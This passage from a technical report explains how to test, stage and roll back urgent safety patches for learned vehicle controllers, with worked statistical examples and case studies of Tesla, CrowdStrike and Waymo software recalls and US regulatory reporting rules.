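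The method can give a badly wrong estimate when a failure occurs in a type of scene that the testers have made less common. In the example, each scene without hard braking has a weight of 0.999/0.5, or about 2. A single crash in one of those scenes would raise the estimate from one in 100,000 to about 21 in 100,000. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling* notes that estimates become more unstable when failures lie in several separate regions. This is a particular danger after a patch because a regression may be far from the original fault, so testers should not rely only on conditions that made the old version fail.

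The result also depends on how common the conditions really are. If vehicles brake hard in one of every 200 scenes, the true crash rate in the example is five times the estimate.

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports a test of two such search methods on a commercial self-driving truck system. In simulated scenes where another vehicle cut in and sensor noise distorted its measured position, both methods found rare failures that plain simulation missed. Finding failures is enough to reject a patch, but estimating their rate also requires correct weights. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with error guarantees for a limited number of runs, which would help a maker that has to state how uncertain its estimate is.

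### Testing one version after another

When a patch fails its tests and the developers produce another version, the chance of accepting a bad one grows with each attempt, as it does over repeated rounds of safe policy improvement. If the team doesn't know how many versions it will test, it can't divide the permitted error equally between them. It could instead allow a 2.5% chance of wrongly accepting the first version, 1.25% for the second, 0.625% for the third and so on, so that the total never exceeds 5%. Showing a failure rate below 1% would then take about 370 trials without a failure for the first version, 440 for the second and 505 for the third.

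The rule of three works only if each version is tested on new scenarios. Suppose the first version fails in 2% of all situations, including six of the 300 in the test suite. The developers correct those six without fixing the underlying cause. The next version passes all 300, so they would infer from the rule of three that its failure rate is probably below 1%, but the true rate is still almost 2%.

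### Weighing another week of testing

More testing would nearly always improve the evidence, but the old fault continues to cause harm in the meantime. Waymo makes a similar argument for introducing driverless cars early, citing a RAND study that modelled different release dates. The study found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. But that argument assumes the new system is already safer than the one it replaces, and a maker cannot assume this about a hasty patch.

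In an example with illustrative numbers, a fault causes an average of 0.5 injuries a week. A patch would reduce this to 0.05, but it has a 20% chance of containing a regression that would cause two injuries a week for two weeks before anyone stops it. Another week of testing would halve that chance.

Waiting adds 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45 injuries, but it lowers the chance of a regression by 10 percentage points, which prevents 0.1 × 2 × 2 = 0.4 injuries. The maker should therefore release the patch now, though the difference is only 0.05 injuries.

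If an interim measure first cuts the old hazard to 0.2 injuries a week, waiting adds only 0.15 injuries and still prevents 0.4, so the maker should keep testing. The table extends the example, assuming that each further week of testing halves the remaining chance of a regression. It leaves out the 0.05 injuries a week that would occur even after a successful patch.

| Extra weeks of testing | Chance of releasing a regression | Expected injuries without restrictions | Expected injuries with restrictions |
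|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 5% | 1.10 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 2.5% | 1.45 | 0.55 |

With restrictions in place, two weeks is best. The third week costs more than it saves because the tests have less left to find.

Real inputs are much less certain. The figure of 0.5 injuries a week might come from five injuries in ten weeks, which is compatible with a true rate of about 0.16 to 1.2. Without restrictions, the decision could go either way within that range. It would also change if the chance of a regression were 25% instead of 20%, or if a regression went unnoticed for three weeks instead of two. With restrictions, immediate release would be the better choice only if the harm from the first extra week were more than two and a half times as large. The maker should therefore repeat the calculation with high and low values, and distrust a result that changes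 easily.

It should also use averages rather than the most likely values. Suppose a regression has a 90% chance of causing 0.5 injuries a week and a 10% chance of causing 15.5. The average is two, as in the example. An engineer who entered only the most likely value would estimate that another week of testing prevents 0.1 injuries instead of 0.4, and would release the patch too early. The estimated harm from delaying a security fix should also be an average. A 5% chance that someone publishes a working attack next week, leading to ten injuries, adds 0.5 injuries to that estimate.

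When the comparison is close, the maker may gain more by changing the inputs than by estimating them more precisely. If it could detect and stop a regression in three days instead of two weeks, another week of testing would prevent only about 0.09 injuries. Releasing the patch immediately would then be better, even with the restrictions in place.

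## Releasing the patch in stages

In a staged rollout, the maker gives the new version to a small part of the fleet first and widens the release only if predefined conditions are met. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends shadow mode after the offline and simulator tests, then a limited release with guardrails. The maker releases the new version to the whole fleet only after testing its monitoring and rollback.

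| Stage | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode: the new version runs but the old one acts | Software crashes, slow computation, and different decisions on live inputs | What follows from the new version's own actions |
| Supervised operation: a trained person can take over | How its actions play out, and how other people react | Rare faults, and what would have happened without a takeover |
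| A small share of the fleet, such as 1% to 10% | Faults in ordinary use and on ordinary hardware | Rarer faults, and problems that need many patched units |
| Wider steps, such as 50% and then everyone | Rarer faults, and the effects of patched units on each other | Very rare faults, and any that need a season or place not yet met |

### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the new version receives the same live inputs as the version in control and records what it would have done. *An Overview about Emerging Technologies of Autonomous Driving* (2023) credits Tesla with first proposing shadow mode for mass-produced cars, as a way to select useful data.

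Live inputs expose faults that isolated tests miss. *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes staged upgrades to a simulated robot's skills. Isolated tests caught 60% of the regressions detected, and shadow mode caught the other 40%. One type, in which the robot kept retrying an action, showed up only in shadow mode. The researchers had planted the faults, and the live inputs were simulated, so the 40% is not an estimate for real fleets.

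Shadow mode has the same weakness as a comparison on recorded data, because the old version's actions determine every input. Suppose a car is 60 metres from the vehicle ahead and closing at 20 m/s. The patched version would start braking at 4 m/s² now, while the old version waits another second. With the patched version in control, the car would be closing at 16 m/s after that second, with 42 metres left, and would need to brake at about 3 m/s² to avoid a collision. In shadow mode, the car is still closing at 20 m/s, with 40 metres left, and needs 5 m/s². The patched version's logged commands may therefore include harder braking than it would have needed if it had been in control. Engineers also cannot tell from the log whether the driver behind would have coped with the earlier braking.

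Engineers should score shadow logs for progress as well as predicted collisions. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared planners' published scores on recorded scenes with their scores in interactive simulation. Distance from the recorded path again did not predict the simulation results. A combined score for collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort ranked eight planners in nearly the same order as the simulation did (a rank correlation of 0.90). But the planner with the best collision score came only fifth in simulation, where it drove cautiously and was penalized for being slow. Even when logs are scored for both, a good score is weaker evidence than the correlation suggests, because a patch usually differs much less from its predecessor than these planners did from each other.

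Shadow mode also needs a computer that can run two versions at once. If the vehicle's computer cannot, the maker can record the inputs and run the new version on another computer, but that will not reveal delays or overheating on the vehicle's hardware.

### Choosing the first group

The patched version first takes control under supervision. In a car, a safety driver sits ready to take over, and a pump maker might test it on patients under observation in a clinic. Each takeover prevents harm but also keeps engineers from seeing whether the controller would have recovered, so they should simulate the rest of the scene to estimate this.

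The first group from the ordinary fleet has to encounter the original hazard often enough to show whether the fix works, and it has to be varied enough to reveal regressions elsewhere. A random sample may not encounter the hazard often enough. If 100 cars receive the patch and 2% of the fleet has a particular older camera, there is a 13% chance that none of the 100 has it. The season can also be wrong, as it would be for a school-bus fix released in July, when few school buses are running.

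A maker can solve this by choosing two groups, one from the places and hardware where the hazard is common and one at random. If the season when the hazard occurs is months away, the maker may have to release the patch before then, but it should keep the interim restriction until the patched version has encountered the hazard.

*Safe Software Deployment* (2024), guidance from CISA and the FBI in the US and the ACSC in Australia, lists further differences to cover, including firmware versions, settings, geography, and connection speed and reliability. How the cars are used also matters, because owners who volunteer for early releases may drive more attentively than others, and a company test car that runs all day rarely wakes from standby.

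### How much a stage can detect

If a regression causes harm at a constant rate, the chance of at least one event during a stage is

1 − exp(−rate × exposure)

A fleet of 10,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day drives 100,000 hours a day in total. For this fleet, the table gives the chance that a three-day stage produces at least one event.

| Rate of the regression | 1% of the fleet (3,000 hours) | 10% (30,000 hours) | 50% (150,000 hours) |
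|---|---|---|---|
| One per 10,000 hours | 26% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| One per 100,000 hours | 3% | 26% | 78% |
| One per million hours | 0.3% | 3% | 14% |

Three days at 1% without a fault are therefore good evidence only against frequent faults. To have a 95% chance of seeing a regression that occurs once per 100,000 hours, the maker would have to keep the release at 1% for 300 days, at 10% for 30 days or at 50% for six days.

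Someone also has to recognise the event and report it to the maker. If the maker hears about only one in five events, the 95% in the table falls to 45%.

A 95% chance of detection means accepting an average of three events, which is unacceptable if each one is a serious crash, so the maker should also watch for milder events with the same cause. If the regression causes one crash per 100,000 hours and 50 episodes of needless hard braking per crash, a three-day stage at 1% has a 78% chance of producing at least one such episode. Hard braking also happens for good reasons, so reviewers need to examine the episodes or compare the rate of hard braking with the old version's before concluding that the patch is at fault.

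### Signals and stopping rules

A maker that counts only the original fault will miss regressions. For a car, it should also track hard braking, stalls, human takeovers, requests for remote help, guard activations, computing delays and temperatures. An improvement in some of these measures may not mean the car is safer. For example, guard activations fall when the policy drives better, but also when the guard has stopped working.

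The maker should write its stopping rules before the release, when nobody yet has a reason to explain away a bad result. CISA, FBI and ACSC recommend written playbooks with acceptable error rates, staff responses and a chain of escalation, and note that a team may need an automatic way to halt the rollout. A plan for a car might include these rules:

| Observation on patched units | Response |
|---|---|
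| A collision that the patch may have caused | Halt the rollout and suspend the patched units until engineers have reviewed it |
| Hard braking, stalls or takeovers more frequent than on old units | Stop widening, and roll back if the statistical test reaches its limit |
| A unit stops sending data | Count it as a failure until someone finds the reason |
| Too few encounters with the original hazard | Stay at this stage |

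Testers should compare patched units with units still running the old version on the same days, because last month's figures may come from different weather. Suppose patched cars do 10% of the fleet's driving, under the same conditions as the rest. If the patch has no effect, they should account for about 10% of the hard braking, whatever the weather. The chance that they would account for 6 or more of the first 20 episodes is then about 1%. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) develops a sequential test for comparing event counts like these.

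*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes sequential tests from Netflix. The tests compare whole distributions because an average can stay the same while the worst cases get worse. For example, a patch could reduce a car's shortest following distances without changing the average. The paper also includes a rule for stopping when any remaining difference is too small to matter. Without one, the test of a harmless release might never end.

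Even a fair comparison can mislead if it is made under temporary conditions. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) warns that a retrained model may have learned the disturbance that prompted the retraining. A policy retrained on a month of snow could beat the old one in snow but drive worse after the thaw, so the maker should keep comparing the two versions until the weather changes.

### Keeping a tested rollback

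The maker also has to check that returning to the old version works in practice. In the experiment by Qin and colleagues, rollback restored a safe, working state in only about 80% of attempts. The researchers had disturbed the robot's sensors, movements or surroundings, and the old version presumably faced the same disturbances. The maker should therefore rehearse rollback in bad conditions as well as in a parked car with a good connection.

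Before the first stage, the maker should install and remove the patch on every type of hardware in the fleet, then run a short driving test. Keeping the old version on each car avoids a second download if the patch has to be removed. If a car can change software only when parked, the maker also needs a command that disables the affected function at once.

### Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta 10.3

Late on 23 October 2021, Tesla released a new version of its driver-assistance software to owners in a limited early-access programme. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), customers began reporting false collision warnings and false emergency braking the next morning. Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update for cars that had not yet installed it. On affected cars, it disabled the two functions, returned the software to an earlier version, or did both.

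By that evening, engineers had reproduced the fault and written a fix. They tested it overnight, began sending it out on Monday morning and decided on a recall on Tuesday. Tesla reported in its first filing that all but 17 cars had the fix by 29 October. The final count of recalled cars was 11,728, and Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries. The faulty version was 10.3 and the corrected one was 10.3.1, according to the NHTSA statement in Claims Journal's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 12,000 U.S. Vehicles Over Software Communication Error* (2021).

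The update had broken communication between two chips when a car woke from certain standby modes. The neural networks that process video then ran less consistently and sometimes estimated negative velocities for other vehicles, which could trigger the brakes. A test that began with the computer fully awake would have missed this fault.

The early-access programme limited the damage to a small part of Tesla's fleet, but a smaller first step within it might have limited it further. Tesla received 39 reports, or about one per 300 cars. At that rate, a first group of 1% of the cars in the programme (117 cars) would have had a 32% chance of producing at least one report over the same period, and a group of 10% would have had a 98% chance. Automatic alerts for unusual emergency braking might have revealed the problem sooner than customer reports did. Disabling emergency braking as an interim measure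 also removed protection against real collisions.

### CrowdStrike's July 2024 update

CrowdStrike sells computer security software. Its failed update was a file of configuration data, not a learned model, but the release process is relevant to any large fleet.

The new file required the program to compare 21 values, but the program supplied only 20. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that earlier tests had accepted anything in the 21st position, so the program had never read it. When the new file made it do so, Windows crashed. Four earlier files of the same kind had worked on customers' computers, but none of them used the 21st value, so their success could not show whether this fault existed.

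CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC on 19 July and withdrew it 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that the file had crashed more than eight million devices by then, or about 100,000 a minute. Withdrawing it did not repair computers that had already crashed, and people had to fix many of them by hand. The number of protected Windows computers online did not return to about 99% of its usual level until 29 July.

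Before the crash, CrowdStrike already released new versions of its program in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Configuration files skipped these safeguards because they were meant for responding quickly to new threats. The company has since begun releasing them to a small group first and then to successively wider groups, with a waiting period after each step. A first group of 1,000 computers would almost certainly have exposed the crash within minutes.

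Makers of learned controllers send out similar files, such as maps, alarm thresholds and limits on operating scope. An interim restriction may be one of these files, so it too should go to a few units first, even if only for several minutes.

### A 2026 release to older cars

Tesla's FSD v14 Lite is a compressed driving model for cars with the older HW3 computer, which has roughly an eighth of the newer computer's memory bandwidth. Tesla began releasing it in late June 2026 and widened the release on 21 July. More and more owners then reported overheating warnings, according to the Chinese technology outlet 快科技's *特斯拉v14 Lite被指烤坏HW3老电脑！大量车主报过热罢工 有人直接烧坏* (2026). One computer reached 96°C, above the 90°C at which Tesla's software records a fault. Affected cars stopped assisting the driver until the computer had cooled, and some owners said their computer needed replacing. At least four owners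 described the same failure to the news site Electrek, according to 凤凰网's *主板烧到96℃能煎蛋！特斯拉老车主破大防：别更FSD V14 Lite* (2026).

The cause is not established. 快科技 reports that the same fault code existed years before v14 Lite, often because of low coolant or a blocked radiator, and that Tesla had not confirmed that the software damaged any hardware. A wider release would also produce more reports even if the failure rate had not changed. Comparing warnings per hour of use between updated cars and similar cars still on the old version, in the same heat, would help identify the cause. If the software did cause the damage, a rollback would protect the remaining cars but could not restore a burnt-out computer. The first group for such a release should therefore include old cars in hot places, and the release should stop if temperatures rise, before anything fails.

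*Watch Tesla FSD v14 Lite drive over a giant log without stopping* (Lambert, 2026) describes another incident, in which an owner said the next version, v14.1 Lite, drove over a log at 32 mph. One event can't show whether this was a regression, because the previous version might have done the same.

By 4 December 2026, Tesla had begun sending assisted-driving software in batches to cars in China, but only to those with the newer computer, according to 新浪科技's *特斯拉辅助驾驶分批推送，官网调整产品选项* (2026). The software cannot yet handle motorway toll stations, so drivers must take over before they reach one.

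### Staging a security fix

A slow rollout leaves most units open to attack, and attackers can use the patch itself to find the flaw, as CISA, the FBI and ACSC also warn.

This example compares two plans for the fleet of 10,000 cars, assuming the cars drive evenly around the clock. The slow plan holds the patch at 1% of the fleet for three days and 10% for four days before releasing it to all cars. The fast plan holds it at 1% for two hours, 10% for six hours and 50% for 16 hours.

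| | Slow plan (7 days) | Fast plan (1 day) |
|---|---|---|
| Driving on the new version before full release | 43,000 hours | 36,000 hours |
| Chance of seeing a regression that occurs once per 10,000 hours | 99% | 97% |
| Exposure of unpatched cars, in days of the whole fleet | 6.6 | 0.6 |

The fast plan gathers nearly as much evidence and cuts exposure to attack by about 90%. But most of its evidence arrives after half the fleet has the patch. If the maker needs six hours to recognise a problem and stop the cars, this regression would cause an average of 0.25 more events at the 10% stage and 1.25 at the 50% stage. The fast plan therefore suits a maker that can detect and stop a problem quickly. A single day may also miss faults that depend on weather or weekend traffic.

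A maker can reduce the conflict by running shadow mode and supervised tests on vehicles it owns and guards, so that outsiders cannot copy the patch. Once it releases the patch more widely, it should move quickly, updating a small group first and then the remaining units, starting with those that attackers can reach most easily. It should keep the interim restrictions on unpatched units. If a patched unit malfunctions, disabling the affected function or stopping the unit may be safer than a rollback, which would restore the vulnerability.

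### When old and new versions meet

During a staged rollout, patched and unpatched cars share the same roads. Waymo's school-bus hotfix, for example, took 12 days to reach every car. Suppose a patched car waits for oncoming traffic in a narrow street where the old version would have gone first. If it meets an unpatched car, that car goes first and there is no problem, but two patched cars might wait for each other indefinitely.

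If a share f of the fleet has the patch and the cars mix evenly, f² of the meetings between fleet cars involve two patched ones. That is one meeting in 10,000 at the 1% stage, one in 100 at 10% and one in four at 50%. A fault that appears only when two patched cars meet could therefore go almost unnoticed until half the fleet has the patch. Other faults appear only when a patched car meets an unpatched one, for instance if the new version sends hazard reports in a format that the old one misreads. These mixed meetings are most common at the 50% stage, when they make up half the total. The maker should simulate both kinds of meeting before release.

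Similar problems can occur between systems that never meet. If a patch makes thousands of home batteries on a power grid respond to a fall in frequency at the same instant, their combined response could destabilise the grid, even though releasing the patch to 1% of the batteries would look harmless.

Mixed fleets also distort the comparison between versions. If a patched car blocks a lane, the unpatched cars behind it stall too, so both groups look worse and the difference between them shrinks. Patching every car in one area and none in another avoids most of this, and patched cars meet each other more often. But the areas may differ in traffic or weather, so the maker should measure how much each area changed from its own pre-release record and compare those changes.

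## Two Waymo fixes and what happened after release

Waymo released a software fix for a fault around school buses in November 2025 and another for a fault in freeway construction zones in June 2026. Similar incidents occurred after both releases. The company's recall reports to NHTSA include enough dates to examine which test or release stage could have caught each fault, but almost nothing about the tests Waymo ran.

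### A release that made cars leave stopped school buses

According to Waymo's report to NHTSA on recall 25E084, the release that caused the school-bus fault dates from 20 August 2025. Its new predictions of other road users' behaviour triggered an older feature that keeps the car from blocking priority vehicles. While a car waited for a school bus, its software could calculate that it was blocking the bus and make it drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

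A test of the predictions alone, or one that ended once the car had stopped, could easily have missed this. It would have shown up in a test that ran the old and new versions of the whole system on scenes where the car has to wait until children finish boarding.

Shadow mode also suits this fault unusually well. The old version would have kept the car stopped, so any command from the new version to start moving would have appeared in the log as a clear difference between the two. Waymo would have had to run the comparison while schools were open. The recall report doesn't mention whether it did.

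Waymo deployed the release broadly in mid-September, nearly four weeks after its date. The company doesn't say what share of its fleet had the release before then. If a tenth of the fleet had it, and those cars drew citations at the same rate per car as the whole fleet later did (12 citations in about 50 days), the chance of at least one citation in those weeks was about 46%. A rollout stage that relied on outside complaints could therefore have passed without a warning.

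Waymo's field monitoring detected the first event that the company linked to the fault. On 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then proceeded before the stop arm had retracted. A media report that showed a car passing a bus in Atlanta on the same date led NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October. That car came out of a side street, stopped, and then drove around the front of the bus near children who were getting off. The two descriptions differ slightly, and the filings do not establish whether they refer to the same event.

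### From the first event to the last updated car

The repair took 56 days from the first known event:

| Period in 2025 | Days | What Waymo did |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September to 30 October | 38 | Noticed a rise in such events, found the cause, developed a change and decided on a hotfix |
| 30 October to 5 November | 6 | Prepared the release |
| 5 to 17 November | 12 | Updated the fleet in steps |

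Two-thirds of the time had passed before Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to release a hotfix, so faster detection would probably have saved more days than a shorter test programme. The committee chose the hotfix on the same day that it commissioned an analysis of how dangerous the behaviour was, without waiting for a precise estimate of the risk. That seems right for a fault whose fix was nearly ready.

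The fault appeared only with the 20 August release, so Waymo might have been able to remove it sooner by returning to the previous software. A rollback would have undone more than two months of other changes, and the report does not mention whether Waymo considered one.

Another option was to keep the cars off the road when school buses were running. Austin's school district asked Waymo to do this, and NHTSA asked in an email of 24 November whether Waymo had complied or planned to (Topka 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The district said that Waymo refused, according to techyes' *Waymo school buses probe*. Atlanta's schools made the same request, Education Week (2026) reported. Restricting the cars by time of day would have been simple to specify, since buses run to a timetable, but Waymo would have lost rides at two busy times of day. Restricting them by area would have worked less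 well, because buses stop all along their routes and not only outside schools.

The report's only description of testing for the hotfix is that deployment followed "successful validation". The hotfix stops the system from prioritizing clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus. That change could cause regressions. A car might now stay put when an ambulance needs to get past, or wait indefinitely for a parked bus whose driver has left the lights on. Testers would need scenes for both situations and for each of the other school-bus changes that Waymo included in the same release.

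It is also unclear whether Waymo retrained anything. The description of the remedy fits either a new rule in ordinary code or a retrained planner, and the August change to the predictions is similarly ambiguous. Whether there was retraining affects how much the regression tests had to cover.

### Incidents after the school-bus fix

*Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses* (Shepardson, 2025) reported that when Waymo announced the recall in December, it said it believed the updates had meaningfully improved performance. Austin's records give this some support. The school district documented 19 illegal passes in roughly the first three months of the school year, through 24 November, and four more by late January. But four events are too few to show how large the improvement was, and schools were closed for part of those two months.

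The records also show that the fix was incomplete. At least five of the 19 passes came after Waymo said it had issued an update, techyes reported. Some of those cars may not have received it yet, since the rollout lasted until 17 November. But the district reported another pass on 1 December, when every affected car had the new software.

The best-documented later case involved a different failure. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus picking up children. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, the car then sent its remote assistance service the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

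The hotfix had worked as intended, at least until the car requested remote help. A simulation of the driving software would probably have scored the scene as a pass. To find this failure, testers would have had to show the remote staff the images they see in service and count their wrong answers. They could also have tested a rule that rejects a "No" when the car's sensors detect an extended stop arm. The NTSB report doesn't describe what the sensors had detected, and the agency had not determined a probable cause when it published the report in March. It is also investigating similar incidents in Austin, including one two days later with a bus on a special-needs route.

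### The recall query

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query is meant to assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. According to the filing, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026), "a majority" of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025. NHTSA marked both Waymo's count and the total as confidential.

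The Austin district's count is hard to reconcile with that statement, because the district had documented 19 of its 23 incidents within a week of the end of the rollout. NHTSA probably counted incidents from other cities, from later months or from Waymo's own reports.

Most incidents can also occur after a fix that worked fairly well. The faulty release was in broad use for about nine weeks before the rollout ended, or 18 million miles at two million a week. Suppose the fleet then drove 114 million miles over 38 school weeks, an average of three million a week. If the fix removed 80% of incidents per mile, the fleet would still have had about a quarter more incidents after it than before. NHTSA's count may cover a shorter period, which would make the result look worse for Waymo.

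What would settle the matter is the number of incidents per encounter with a stopped bus, separated by software version and by cause. NHTSA asked for nearly all the necessary data in December 2025. Its letter to Waymo, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), requested

- the number of times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus
- the software version running at the time of each incident
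- the role of remote assistance, including the criteria for letting a car proceed
- every related test, with its measures, criteria and findings
- every related change to the system since March 2020, including the versions before and after it.

According to Bot Mutiny, Waymo said in its reply to the query that it had received no citations since March, which suggests that citations continued for some months after the hotfix. If Waymo has changed the software again since November 2025, the recent clean period is evidence about the later versions, not the recall fix. The query is not a finding that the fix failed, and NHTSA could close it without action or press for a new or wider recall.

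### Freeway construction zones

The second fault had no clear starting date. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 driving systems produced since March 2022. Comparing old and new versions could not have revealed a fault that every version shared. Waymo would have needed to test new scenarios or search for failures by varying the layout of road works.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Test or stage that could have helped |
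|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned works in Phoenix, in six events | Staged ramp closures that are missing from the car's map |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes | Closed lanes beside the car, with another hazard in its own lane |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updated the fleet and resumed freeway driving on 25 June | Supervised driving past many real closures at night |
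| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents involving closed lanes | The June tests, repeated on every later release |
| 9 November | Three more cars entered a closure | A rule that suspends freeway driving after the first repeat |

After the April events, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operation learned of closures and responded to them. This addressed the kind of closure involved in those events. In May, however, cars entered by a different route, driving between cones from the lane next to the closure. Like the flood restriction described earlier, the first measure seems to have been based too closely on the details of the initial incidents. Before the restriction was lifted, testers could have looked for other ways a car might enter the same roadworks.

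Waymo said that in the May events the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much weight to avoiding some other freeway hazard, or both. The report does not state how many of the seven cars each cause affected. The causes need different fixes, because better recognition won't help a car that detects the construction zone but gives too much weight to another hazard.

The school-bus fault also came from a sensible aim that outweighed a more important one. Tests that present one hazard at a time cannot find such conflicts, but a simulator could test hazards in pairs. Twenty kinds of hazard make 190 pairs, which is a manageable number to simulate even with several variations of each.

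Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May and decided on a recall on 8 June. The new software improved recognition of construction zones and gave them more weight relative to other hazards. It also slowed the car when the car might already be in a construction zone, which limits the harm if recognition fails. But a car that slows on a freeway because of a few stray cones could be hit from behind, so the tests should have included cones left on the shoulder and works vehicles parked beside an open lane. Waymo also changed how it prepares for planned closures and gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one.

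Freeway driving resumed nine days after the first cars got the update and four days before the last ones did. The report does not specify whether Waymo kept the remaining cars off freeways until they had it, and it contains no test results.

Nine days may have been enough if the cars passed many closures, but counting miles or cars would exaggerate the evidence. The 13 entries in April and May happened on only three dates. Cars that meet the same closure on the same night see the same cones and signs, so they are not independent trials. Counting each closure once would be safer. By the rule of three, about 300 different closures without an entry would show, with 95% confidence, that the cars enter fewer than 1% of them.

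### The closed lanes of autumn 2026

Closed-lane incidents continued after the remedy. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cites recall documents that list eight between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from them. The 9 November incidents appear to be the ones in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, which reports that three cars entered a closure on US 101 near Burlingame that week. The next day, a Waymo car tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, and drove briefly onto the shoulder.

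California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. The department called the driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the new incidents had come after the restrictions and corrections that followed the May events. The order stays in force until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide.

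Before the June release, Waymo had restricted freeway driving after six events in April and again after seven in May. In the autumn, its cars were still using freeways after eight events. A stopping rule written in June could have required Waymo to treat a single repeat as evidence against the fix and restore the restriction until engineers had explained the repeat. Such a rule would sometimes suspend the service over a harmless event, but a repair's second failure warrants a stricter response than its first.

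The gap in reported incidents between 25 June and 30 September also needs an explanation. At the rate of eight incidents in 37 days, the fleet would have had about 21 in that period. If it had none, something probably changed around the beginning of October. A later release might have weakened the remedy, or Waymo might have begun driving on different roads. The new recall also covers the sixth generation of Waymo's driving system, while the June recall covered only the fifth, so the fix may not have worked equally well on both. Alternatively, incidents may have occurred over the summer, and the documents may count only those from October onward. The published accounts do not show which explanation is correct, and each calls for a different test.

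Waymo filed the new recall, 26E086, on 19 November. Rivers says it covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the entire fleet. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a press report of 3,871 vehicles, but that is the figure from the June recall and may be a mistake. Waymo was still working on the remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), so the ban on freeway driving is the interim measure.

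A second recall on the same day concerned police officers and other emergency staff who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions and then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had completed the update on 6 November. As with the school buses, the cars had trouble staying stopped. Testers could look for this fault by hiding the officer behind a passing lorry for different lengths of time, such as one second and five seconds, and checking that the car keeps obeying the last command.

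### What Waymo's crash record can settle

Waymo says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Even if the real advantage is much smaller, if Waymo took its whole fleet off the road in response to these faults, many passengers would travel with human drivers instead, and some would be hurt in crashes that the robotaxis would have avoided. Human drivers also pass school buses, and they were driving five of the six vehicles that passed the bus in Austin on 12 January. Waymo's Safety Board considered how often human drivers do this before it decided on the 2025 recall.

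However, the crash record cannot show whether either fix worked. When Waymo filed the recall, it knew of no collision caused by the school-bus fault, so its crash rate would have looked the same with or without the fault. A Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, but federal investigations of that crash are separate, and published accounts do not link it to the school-bus fault. A crash rate averaged over all driving is also a poor measure of how the cars behave during a few seconds beside children crossing the road, or in a closed lane where people are working on foot.

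A restriction limited to the hazard keeps most of the benefit that Waymo claims. The freeway ban, for example, leaves the cars in service on other roads. It also moves freeway trips onto those roads, so Waymo should compare crashes and near misses there before and after the ban.

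## Rules for urgent software changes to road vehicles

No major vehicle regulation includes a test specifically for urgent safety patches. Regulators in the United States, Europe and China do not specify how many scenarios a maker must rerun, how many negative flips are acceptable or how long a staged rollout should last. Their rules mostly cover who must be told about a change, whether the maker must wait for permission, and what happens if the fix doesn't work.

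### Federal rules in the United States

In the US, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal agency approves a car before sale or a software update before release. The federal safety standards deal mainly with equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, so retraining a driving policy can greatly change how the car drives without affecting its certification.

A manufacturer's main federal duty when making an urgent fix is to file a recall report. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* requires the manufacturer to report a defect to NHTSA within five working days of determining that it is related to safety. Because the five days run from that decision rather than from the first incident or the patch's release, a manufacturer can repair its whole fleet before filing. Waymo filed its school-bus report 23 days after the last affected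 car had the new software. Manufacturers therefore have some control over when the five days begin, although NHTSA has fined some for deciding too late.

The first report must identify the maker, the affected vehicles and the defect. Details not yet available can follow later. In Waymo's flooded-road recall, for example, NHTSA asked for a description of the remedy. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), its letter on the freeway defect, records only that the new software would detect construction zones and avoid entering them, and contains no request for an amended report. Neither letter contains a request for test results.

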